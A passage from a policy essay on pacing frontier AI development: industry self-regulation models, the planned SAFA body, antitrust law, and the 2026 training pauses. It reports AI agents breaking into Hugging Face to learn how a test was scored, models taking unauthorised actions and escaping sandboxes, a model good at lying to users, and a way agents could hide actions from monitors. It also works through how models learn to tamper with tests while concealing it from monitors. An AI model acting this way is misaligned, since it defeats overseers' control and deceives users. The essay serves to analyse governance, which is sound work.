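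Operators also have more immediate reasons to care about their grades. They jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires them to belong to INPO and uses the grades in setting premiums. Chief executives see the grades of one another's plants at private meetings, so the head of a badly run company is embarrassed in front of peers whose companies share the insurance risk.

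INPO relies on the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), as well as on peer pressure. Rees describes how INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. INPO couldn't close the plant, but the NRC could, and did so in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's directors a damning assessment of its management, and the two top executives soon left.

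Even two layers of inspection can miss a serious danger. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a deep hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Neither INPO, the industry's own inspection body, nor the NRC, the federal regulator, had noticed it.

An industry programme can achieve very little if nobody checks or enforces it. After a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the Canadian chemical industry created a programme called Responsible Care, which the American industry association adopted in 1988. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the programme's American members with other chemical companies and found that the members were reducing their pollution more slowly. At that time, nobody outside a company had to check whether it followed the programme, and the industry association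 did not expel members that ignored it, so a company could benefit from the programme's reputation without paying for improvements.

The nuclear industry also had an advantage that AI developers lack. When INPO began, most American utilities had regional monopolies, so a company lost no customers by teaching another how to run a reactor safely. AI developers compete for the same customers, so they have more reason to keep a rival's engineers out.

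### Brokers that must obey a private regulator

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) shows how a private body can bind companies that do compete. It regulates more than 3,000 American brokerage firms, which buy and sell shares and other investments for customers. FINRA is a private non-profit organisation, but its power comes from a law, the Securities Exchange Act:

- A brokerage firm that deals with the public generally has to join.
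- The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, reviews FINRA's rules and must approve most of them before they take effect.
- FINRA can fine or suspend members, and expel those that break its rules or federal securities law.
- A firm or broker can appeal to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

FINRA can also demand documents and testimony from its members. A firm that resigns to avoid this loses the right to deal with the public. In the inequality *c* < *p* × *F*, compulsory evidence raises the chance of detection (*p*), and the threat of exclusion raises the penalty (*F*) to the value of the whole business.

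Government supervision also makes these powers easier to defend in court. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges were concerned that a private body would be using government power without enough government control.

A regulator with legal power may still fail to use it well. In 2009 a committee of FINRA's board reported that its examiners had missed chances to uncover the frauds of Bernard Madoff and Allen Stanford. FINRA and its predecessor had received several warnings about Stanford's business, but examiners did not follow them up properly, partly because they were unsure whether the investments he sold fell under their authority.

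### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to set up a similar body for AI. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), a Chinese news report, traces the public proposal to 14 July 2026, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested an American-led standards body modelled on FINRA instead of a new federal agency. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the companies were working on one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

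Most of the known details come from anonymous sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, published on 24 September, and from other outlets' accounts of it. The provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* lists four functions:

- supporting outside organisations that test models before release
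- setting guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents
- defining what developers' voluntary safety commitments require in practice
- setting qualifications for independent auditors of models and companies

The companies have not decided whether SAFA will also test models. The US Commerce Department already has a testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Some members of the working group think CAISI has too few resources to test frontier models thoroughly and want SAFA to run additional tests.

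At first Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted federal oversight. The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private body, but Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the order did not win enough support within the administration. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that the heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea. The White House then told the three companies to reach an industry consensus before the government became involved. They now plan to start without the government, though some of their representatives still hope for a link to it later.

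The industry already has a joint organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded in 2023 and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum supports safety research, publishes recommended practices and helps its members share information about threats, but it does not license or punish developers. According to 李, the proposed SAFA is meant to have more power to carry out its standards and could take part directly in testing. A person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, since companies and policymakers sometimes create one mainly to answer public concern.

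The three companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It does not appear to have launched by December 2026, and no chief executive had been announced.

| | INPO | FINRA | SAFA, as planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to join | Every operator belongs, and their insurer requires it | Nearly all firms that deal with the public, by law | Nobody, and membership rules are undecided |
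| Who checks | INPO staff and engineers from other plants | FINRA examiners, who can demand evidence | Outside testers and auditors, and possibly SAFA |
| Penalty | Higher premiums and pressure from other operators | Fines, suspension or expulsion from the business | Not announced |
| Government's role | The NRC can close a plant | The SEC approves rules and hears appeals | None at first |
| Losses shared by all members | Large, and partly set by law | Smaller | Possible, but no shared insurance fund |

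Like INPO and FINRA, SAFA would have the advantage of technical knowledge, because its founders know more about frontier models than most governments do. They also have some reason to fear one another's accidents. The companies were already discussing a standards body before September, but 李 reports that the work became more urgent after OpenAI's agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face during a test. However, a scandal at one AI company can send customers to its rivals, whereas nuclear operators in the 1980s had few customers to gain from a competitor's accident.

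With only three founders, SAFA might reach agreement faster than a large committee. But each founder will prefer tests that its own models already pass. Farrell and Simcoe cite companies in other industries that refused to endorse a design a rival was ready to sell. If one developer has good tools for monitoring its models and another has good filters against dangerous requests, each can argue sincerely that its own strength should be the standard. They could agree quickly by requiring only what all three already do, but that standard would require no changes from them and add little safety.

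The lack of a penalty is a greater weakness. If a founder loses only some goodwill by ignoring SAFA, it will follow easy rules such as incident reporting but may abandon a rule that delays a profitable model by six months. The founders could agree to a penalty by contract, for example by depositing money that a violator would lose. An insurer or a large customer could also require a SAFA audit, as the nuclear operators' insurer requires INPO membership. The reported plans include neither a contractual penalty nor an audit requirement from insurers or customers.

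None of these measures would bind a developer that stays outside SAFA. 李 reports that SAFA would set the thresholds for which models need evaluation, and that Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be in the first round. Some people in the industry fear that the standards could become a barrier to smaller rivals. FINRA can apply its rules to unwilling firms because Congress has made membership a condition of doing business. SAFA has no such law behind it, so its founders would have to slow down while competitors outside it could continue at full speed.

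## Antitrust law: when a safety agreement becomes a cartel

If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to slow down together for the sake of safety, they might be breaking American antitrust law, because good intentions are often no defence. The law exists to prevent cartels, in which companies agree to sell less so that they can charge more. Competitors that jointly delay their next products look much like a cartel.

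### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints, and they have two ways of deciding what is unreasonable.

Courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal per se, which means they don't ask whether the agreement did any harm. Agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output usually fall into this category, whatever the competitors' reasons. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, gives the example of two developers that agree on a minimum price for their safest models to raise money for safety research. That would be price fixing,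 even if they spent all the extra money on safety.

The rule of reason is more lenient, but it may not help a company whose only defence is public safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Court rejected this defence because, under the rule of reason, courts consider how an agreement affects competition, not whether competition is good for the public. Developers that defended a joint slowdown by arguing that racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument. A shared safety test would be easier to defend because it can help customers compare products.

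Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a developer can lawfully slow down on its own. Felstead notes that courts have also refused to find a violation merely because companies adapt to one another's behaviour. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each company keeps to a slower pace for as long as its rival does, without either having to promise anything. Two real companies might lawfully reach the same result by watching each other. But if they discussed their plans, a court could treat the conversation as evidence of an agreement.

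The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both enforce antitrust law, but a promise from federal officials not to sue gives a company only partial protection. State attorneys general can also sue, as can businesses and individuals. Private plaintiffs bring most antitrust cases, and they can normally collect three times their proven losses.

### Four agreements, from safest to riskiest

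No court appears to have ruled on a safety agreement between AI developers, so the table gives only likely outcomes.

| Agreement | Likely treatment | What would make it riskier |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information about threats | Rule of reason, probably lawful | Including prices, release dates or business plans |
| A common safety test | Rule of reason, probably lawful | Designing the test to shut out a rival |
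| A common condition for release | Uncertain | Letting the companies themselves decide who has passed |
| A common limit on the pace of development | Possibly illegal per se | Agreeing on nothing except to slow down |

OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a common test in 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, but they tested only models that were already public. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that they may have limited the tests because they feared regulators, since access to an unreleased model also reveals something about a rival's commercial plans.

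A shared release condition is harder to defend because it can keep a product off the market. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* gives the example of a US executive order that asks developers to let the government examine new frontier models for 30 days before release. Several companies might allow 90 days if their rivals did the same, but a company that did so alone would lose two months to the others. If they agreed on 90 days, a court might treat the agreement as a joint restriction on output.

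The same problem arises when developers want to give a powerful new model only to trusted customers at first, so that Chinese companies cannot copy its abilities through distillation. Limiting access achieves little if another developer sells a comparable model to everyone.

A common limit on pace carries the greatest risk. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that all developers should pause certain work whenever tests found dangerous abilities in any one developer's model. Felstead examined four versions of their plan:

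- If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, there is little legal risk because there is no agreement.
- If the developers sign a contract to pause, a court could well treat it as illegal per se.
- If each developer signs a separate contract with the same outside auditor, who tells all of them to pause when one model fails, the arrangement still resembles a joint limit on output. But the auditor's independence and objective tests would help the developers argue for the rule of reason.
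- If a law requires the pause, developers that obey it do not violate antitrust law.

Developers could also point out that courts sometimes decline to apply the per se rule to a restriction when they have little experience with that kind of arrangement, or when the product could not exist without the restriction. Sports teams, for example, have to agree on rules before they can sell a match. It would be hard to make the second argument for a pause, since companies already sell AI models without one.

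Holland & Knight, an American law firm, advises that a court would view companies more favorably if they funded safety research together but set their own timetables. In Gan's model of three companies, however, more spending on safety reduced the risk of catastrophe far less than the same spending combined with a common rule on speed. If the model is roughly right, companies would reduce the risk most by also agreeing on speed, which is the kind of agreement most likely to be illegal.

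### Existing forms of protection

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects some joint work between competitors. Congress passed it in 1984 for joint research and later extended it to production and standards bodies. Courts must judge the work it covers under the rule of reason. Participants that notify the Justice Department and the FTC can also limit any damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount.

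The Act covers joint experiments, testing and exchanges of research findings, so it would probably protect a common safety test. It excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of a participant's products, and Felstead concludes that it may not cover a pause. He proposes that Congress add a narrow exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, last a limited time and remain open to review. The Act's protection also depends on a contract, which engineers may not have when they discover a dangerous flaw and want to call their counterparts at a rival company.

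A company can instead describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which gives the department's view. A favourable letter normally means the department does not currently intend to challenge the plan, but it doesn't bind private plaintiffs or the states. According to Just Security, a reply often takes months, which is too slow for an emergency. Companies could reduce this problem by asking in advance about a standing procedure, such as a rule on what their engineers may tell one another after an incident.

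In a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity, the Justice Department and the FTC assured companies that sharing technical information about attacks, such as the signature of a malicious program, was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They did not extend this assurance to information about prices, output or business plans. The statement is therefore a good model for sharing information about threats to AI systems, but it doesn't settle whether companies may agree on release dates or the pace of development.

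Some companies remained cautious even after that statement, and Congress added an explicit antitrust exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The law covers traditional cyber threats, but how far it covers AI risks is uncertain. It was due to expire on 11 December 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House of Representatives had voted to extend it through 2035 as part of the annual defence bill.

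Companies also once had more general advice, in guidelines from 2000 that explained how the two agencies would judge collaborations between competitors. The guidelines included "safety zones" for collaborations the agencies would not normally challenge, such as those whose participants together held no more than 20 per cent of a market. The leading AI developers would probably have been too large to qualify, but they could still see from the guidelines how officials would reason. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and later asked for public comments on a replacement, but they do not appear to have published one by December 2026.

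The uncertainty seems to discourage even low-risk cooperation. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from discussing how to counter distillation by foreign companies. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' caution. These accounts come mostly from the industry, which would benefit from looser rules, and commercial rivalry may explain some of the developers' reluctance to cooperate.

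### The dispute of autumn 2026

The question became public in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to pace its development. He wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and suggested that the government mediate or waive antitrust restrictions. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said no waiver was needed.

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," in remarks quoted by Mondaq, a legal analysis website. In business slang, a moat is anything that protects a company from competitors. Ferguson does not oppose all guidance for companies that work together, since he voted in 2024 against withdrawing the guidelines.

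Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust work, suggested that current law could allow cooperation on safety. He offered to meet with any frontier developer that had a concrete concern, and the department was reportedly considering new guidance. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the department's Antitrust Division, argued that companies do not need to coordinate to sell safe products, and that the law already permits legitimate collaboration on safety.

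On 7 October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The same day, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

Much of this dispute arose because the two sides had different kinds of agreement in mind. When officials say that present law is sufficient, they are mostly thinking of shared threat information and joint tests. Amodei's request also covered coordinated limits on development, which the law may well block. People who think companies should never agree to such limits can consistently call the law sufficient, but permission to share threat reports would not let companies agree to the slowdown that others think is necessary.

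Most of the antitrust experts whose views appeared in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) in November opposed an exemption but favoured guidance, especially if the agencies answered companies' requests quickly. One expert warned that even guidance should not invite officials to trade competition against safety, partly because of the engineers' case. If that reading is correct, guidance could make it easier for companies to share information and run joint tests, but it could not make an agreement to slow down lawful.

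### The Banks–Schiff bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had introduced a bill on 23 July that would allow more. Senator Jim Banks's office (2026) described it as a "narrowly tailored antitrust safe harbor" for sharing threat information and coordinating defences. The text of the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) goes further. It would also exempt agreements to delay or limit the release, development or training of AI, if their only purpose is to reduce one of these risks:

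- theft or hostile use of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran
- help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
- serious damage to critical infrastructure
- AI that people can no longer properly oversee or shut down
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of the dangers above
- unauthorised access to AI that creates such a danger or benefits one of the four states

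An agreement to slow down self-improving AI could therefore qualify. Companies would first have to notify the Justice Department in writing, but they would not need its approval. The department would have to keep the notice secret. The bill sets no maximum length for a delay.

The main safeguard is the burden of proof. If sued, a company would have to show that it acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of its conduct served a purpose other than safety. This could be difficult, because a slowdown also saves money on chips and keeps existing models profitable for longer, so a cautious lawyer might still advise against joining an agreement. The attorney general could also ask a court to stop an agreement that seemed likely to increase the overall danger.

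The bill's protection for sharing information does not permit price fixing, boycotts or dividing up a market. This list does not include agreements to delay, so only the purpose test and the court's power to intervene would limit them. An earlier version, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), was stricter. It would have required companies to notify the FTC as well, and either agency could have ended their protection by finding that they were acting in bad faith or unreasonably restricting competition.

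An exemption could also make an agreement easier to enforce. AI companies could each deposit money that they would lose if they broke the agreement, but courts generally will not enforce an illegal contract. If the slowdown were unlawful, a company could break its promise and probably get its deposit back.

*Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Senator Adam Schiff's office, 2026) lists several AI safety groups as endorsers but only one frontier developer, Google. The Law Reform Institute, which had advised the sponsors, also endorsed the bill. The Just Security article was written by people who developed an earlier version of the bill through the Institute.

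Senators had also secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the defence bill earlier in the year (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The full Senate had not begun debating that bill by early November. The Banks–Schiff bill does not appear to have become law by December 2026. If it has not passed by early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

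An American exemption would not protect a company in the European Union. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty bans agreements that restrict competition, explicitly including those that limit technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Article 101 does allow an agreement that improves products or technology if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable and enough competition remains. A separate regulation from 2023 exempts many joint research projects, but generally not agreements to limit output. A shared safety test would therefore be easier to defend in Europe than a joint slowdown, much as in the United States.

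### Do costly standards protect large companies?

Ferguson's suspicion has a sound economic basis. Suppose tests, audits and legal advice cost every developer $10 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of it on compliance, while a start-up with $20 million would spend half.

A large company can profit from a standard that costs it money. If the standard costs it $10 million a year but drives out a rival that was taking $15 million a year of its profit, it gains $5 million a year, whether or not anybody is safer. This is another reason competitors might agree on a costlier standard than necessary. A company's willingness to pay for a safety rule is therefore weak evidence that the rule is worth its cost.

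How much a standard protects large companies from competition depends on whom it covers. A $10 million audit would add only 2% to the cost of a frontier model that took $500 million to train, but it would cost a hundred times as much as a project that adapts an existing model for $100,000.

Open-weight developers, which let anyone download and run their models, face an additional problem because many safeguards, such as filters and user monitoring, work only while the developer runs the model on its own computers. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, would require developers of advanced AI to be able to suspend or shut down their systems, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Open-weight developers can't reliably do this for copies that other people have already downloaded.

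Such a rule could be justified and still help companies that keep their models closed. Open-weight models do pose additional risks because, as Just Security points out, users can cheaply remove their built-in safeguards. A fairer standard might specify the result instead of the method. For instance, a developer could pass if skilled testers failed to get dangerous help from the model even after trying to strip out its safeguards. But this conflicts with the experience of oil tanker inspectors, who found equipment easier to check than results.

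A limit on pace may protect the leaders less than a burdensome test would, because smaller companies can catch up if the leaders stop at a level of capability that others can still reach. But if everyone has to stop large training runs at once, the leaders keep their lead.

There is little direct evidence that safety rules have entrenched large AI companies, and no published study appears to measure what frontier audits cost small developers. One of the Chamber's experts said that industries have long used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards, but the published comment includes no examples. The concern about entrenchment rests mainly on companies' incentives and on experience in other industries. That is enough to justify caution in designing a standard, but not to show that a particular standard is a pretext.

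Legislators have tried to spare small companies by setting size thresholds. According to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), a June 2026 draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have applied its main duties only to companies that had trained a frontier model and earned at least $500 million a year. But revenue does not measure danger, so a well-funded start-up with no sales could build a very capable model and avoid those duties.

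WLRN reports that audits under the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, would depend on a company's revenue and resources. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, adds that duties would also depend on what a system can do, with the lightest duties for companies that only use other developers' AI.

Open membership could also help smaller developers by giving them a say in the standard and access to shared tests. No start-up belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, and membership rules for the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI are undecided. Fees that rise with revenue would make joining affordable. But more members with different interests could slow agreement, as happened among the internet's engineers.

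Outside oversight would address the fear of a cartel most directly, because the companies would no longer decide when to slow down. Under the FRONTIER Act, a government official would license the independent organisations that assess developers. The commerce secretary could also restrict a company's development if it created an "imminent catastrophic risk". Large companies could still lobby these officials for rules that suit them, but a company that slowed down on a government order would not need an antitrust exemption.

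## What companies and governments have promised, and what they did

A developer can lawfully slow down on its own. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause the training of more powerful models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It dropped that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

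The earlier pledge resembled the strategy of a player who is careful whatever its rival does, and who gets nothing in the two-developer game when the rival is fast. Version 3.0 avoids this loss, but it requires restraint only when Anthropic is well ahead. If two developers had the same policy and were a month apart, neither would have to pause, however dangerous their models became. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, companies that are tied can both slow down at the safety threshold, because each expects the other to speed up if it doesn't slow down. A policy based on that model would promise a pause for as long as rivals paused too.

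A promise can be useful even if it is not firm, because other companies may copy the promised practice and legislators may later require it. Anthropic's chief executive calls this a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. This probably works best for practices that cost a company less than losing good engineers would, and a long delay to a profitable model may cost far more.

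### The pauses of 2026

The first pause followed a break-in by OpenAI's agents, AI systems that use software tools to work through a task by themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI was running GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can exploit flaws in real software. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarises OpenAI's account, in which the models found an unknown flaw in an internal server and reached a computer with internet access. They concluded that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, might hold solutions to the test, and broke into it. METR, which investigated the incident, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

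OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Its president, Greg Brockman, said it had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so engineers could work on security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents came to light in late July. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the models were deliberately running without their normal cyber safeguards as part of a test. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set security criteria before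 returning to its previous work.

OpenAI stopped training again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's summary of the month, reports that an automated kill switch failed the same day and that a model kept running for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the result as an "offline world" for models in development.

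On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its flagship model. Fladgate reports that the model was good at lying to users in tests. OpenAI's head of safety systems said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

| Developer and date | Trigger | What stopped | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | The pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI held back its largest planned run until 28 August |
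| Anthropic, announced 31 August | Unauthorised actions by Claude models during tests | Some training of unreleased models, and work on new product features | The training pause lasted several weeks |
| OpenAI, 20 September | A research model's access to the internet | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Training resumed after 11 days |
| OpenAI, 28 September | Poor results in internal safety tests | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI cancelled the release |
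| Anthropic, announced 30 November | No incident, according to Anthropic | The start of training for its next model | A delay of at least six weeks |

### Reacting to incidents or paying for safety?

The four decisions from August and September all followed something that had gone wrong, so they look more like product recalls than like a safety standard that slows developers down. A developer whose agents break into other organisations can expect lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, so it would have reason to stop and make repairs even if it cared only about profit. When GPT-6.1 Astra failed its tests, OpenAI gave up only an upgrade, because it could still sell its main product, GPT-6 Astra.

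*ChatGPT Turns 4* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that OpenAI says its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, though the company does not appear to have published a figure. The pauses show that a frontier developer can halt its most advanced training within days and resume it without lasting disruption, which companies would need to be able to do under an agreement to pace development.

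The summer's events are less encouraging about who decides when training is safe to resume, because OpenAI set its own conditions and judged for itself that it had met them. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another independent safety organisation, reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

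Anthropic's November delay is better evidence that a developer will give up speed for safety, because no incident forced it. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei said the company had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks so that it could protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and improve its alignment work. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead.

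On the other hand, only Anthropic knows when it would otherwise have started, so outsiders can't confirm how long the delay was. Some of the work also benefits the company directly, since stolen weights would let a rival copy its most valuable product. Six weeks is also short compared with the optimal delays in models of racing companies. In Gan's main scenario, the best common rule adds 51 months to an 18-month race. That scenario assumes an extreme level of danger, but even a much milder version of the rule would add far more than six weeks.

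Anthropic also adopted an experimental rule that, after training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model in research on making future models more capable. Amodei presents this as a small step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he said the wait could grow longer. If a company trained such a model every four months, it would be unable to use its newest model for this research about 12 per cent of the time. Research would slow by less than that, because the company could still use the previous model.

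Developers can drop a voluntary practice when competition or convenience outweighs it. In September, Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the British government's AI Security Institute for testing before release. Fladgate calls this a first for a major model. For two years, most leading developers, including Anthropic, had voluntarily given the institute such access, which it had no legal power to require.

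### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

A rule on readable reasoning would restrict how a company may train a model, whereas a pause restricts when it may do so. Developers can search a model's written reasoning for signs of deception or other misbehaviour, but this is useful only if the text reflects what the model is doing. Developers such as OpenAI therefore try not to reward or penalise the written reasoning directly during training, even when it contains something they dislike.

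Suppose a model earns 1 point for each program that passes a test. Honest work passes 40 per cent of the time, and tampering with the test succeeds 90 per cent of the time. A monitor reads the model's reasoning, and the developer deducts 1 point whenever the model writes about tampering.

| What the model does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.4 |
| Tampers and writes about it | 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 |
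| Tampers without writing about it | 0.9 |

Training favours whatever earns the most reward, so the model learns from the penalty to tamper without saying so. OpenAI researchers reported a similar result in 2025. When they penalised a model for reasoning about cheating, it often went on cheating but stopped mentioning it. The model then looks better behaved but is harder to monitor.

A developer that leaves the reasoning alone gives up an easy way to correct bad behaviour, and may have to hide the raw text from customers or replace it with a summary. A stricter standard that required readable reasoning could be a much greater burden. Designers might be able to build faster models that pass long lists of numbers from one step to the next instead of words, and the standard would forbid them. Nobody knows how large that safety tax would be for a frontier model. If it were large, one developer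 that abandoned readable text could put pressure on all the others to do the same.

Readable reasoning may also be losing its value as a safeguard without anyone breaking a rule. OpenAI has reported that written reasoning became less reliable for monitoring in GPT-6 Astra. Brockman said monitoring may become less effective as advanced models do more of their computation without showing it. A standard that only required developers to leave the text alone would not solve this. It would have to require evidence that monitoring still works, for example by giving a model a hidden reason to misbehave and measuring how often a monitor notices.

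On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. To pass the first, they would mainly have to show that people can still monitor their models.

The company's preferred measure for these thresholds is perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower numbers meaning better prediction. It is exp(−*L*), where *L* is the average natural logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next. If a model gives every correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10.

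Perplexity would be easy to calculate, but rivals would need to use the same text and count words in the same way. The text would have to stay secret, or a model could score well just because it had seen the text in training. A developer can use reinforcement learning to make a model much better at hacking or research without improving its prediction of ordinary text, so a threshold based on perplexity alone could miss the abilities that worry people most. OpenAI says it will publish its own progress on perplexity, even though the figures are commercially sensitive.

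### The open letter and Amodei's plan

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, but it does not ask for a pause. It argues that competing companies and states each face pressure not to slow down alone and have no way to slow down together, the same problem found in models of how they compete.

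More than 1,200 people had signed by the time of The Decoder's report, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The signatories disagreed about what should follow. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, another AI company, wanted developers to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. Because of these disagreements, the signatures are only weak evidence of support for any particular rule, though they are good evidence of concern inside the industry.

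On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, he wrote, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what misaligned agents could do. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He said he had seen little point in a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He thought current models would make an extra year or two of safety research very productive.

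His plan has three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives an independent team continuing access to its staff and systems.
- **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where antitrust law stands in the way.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

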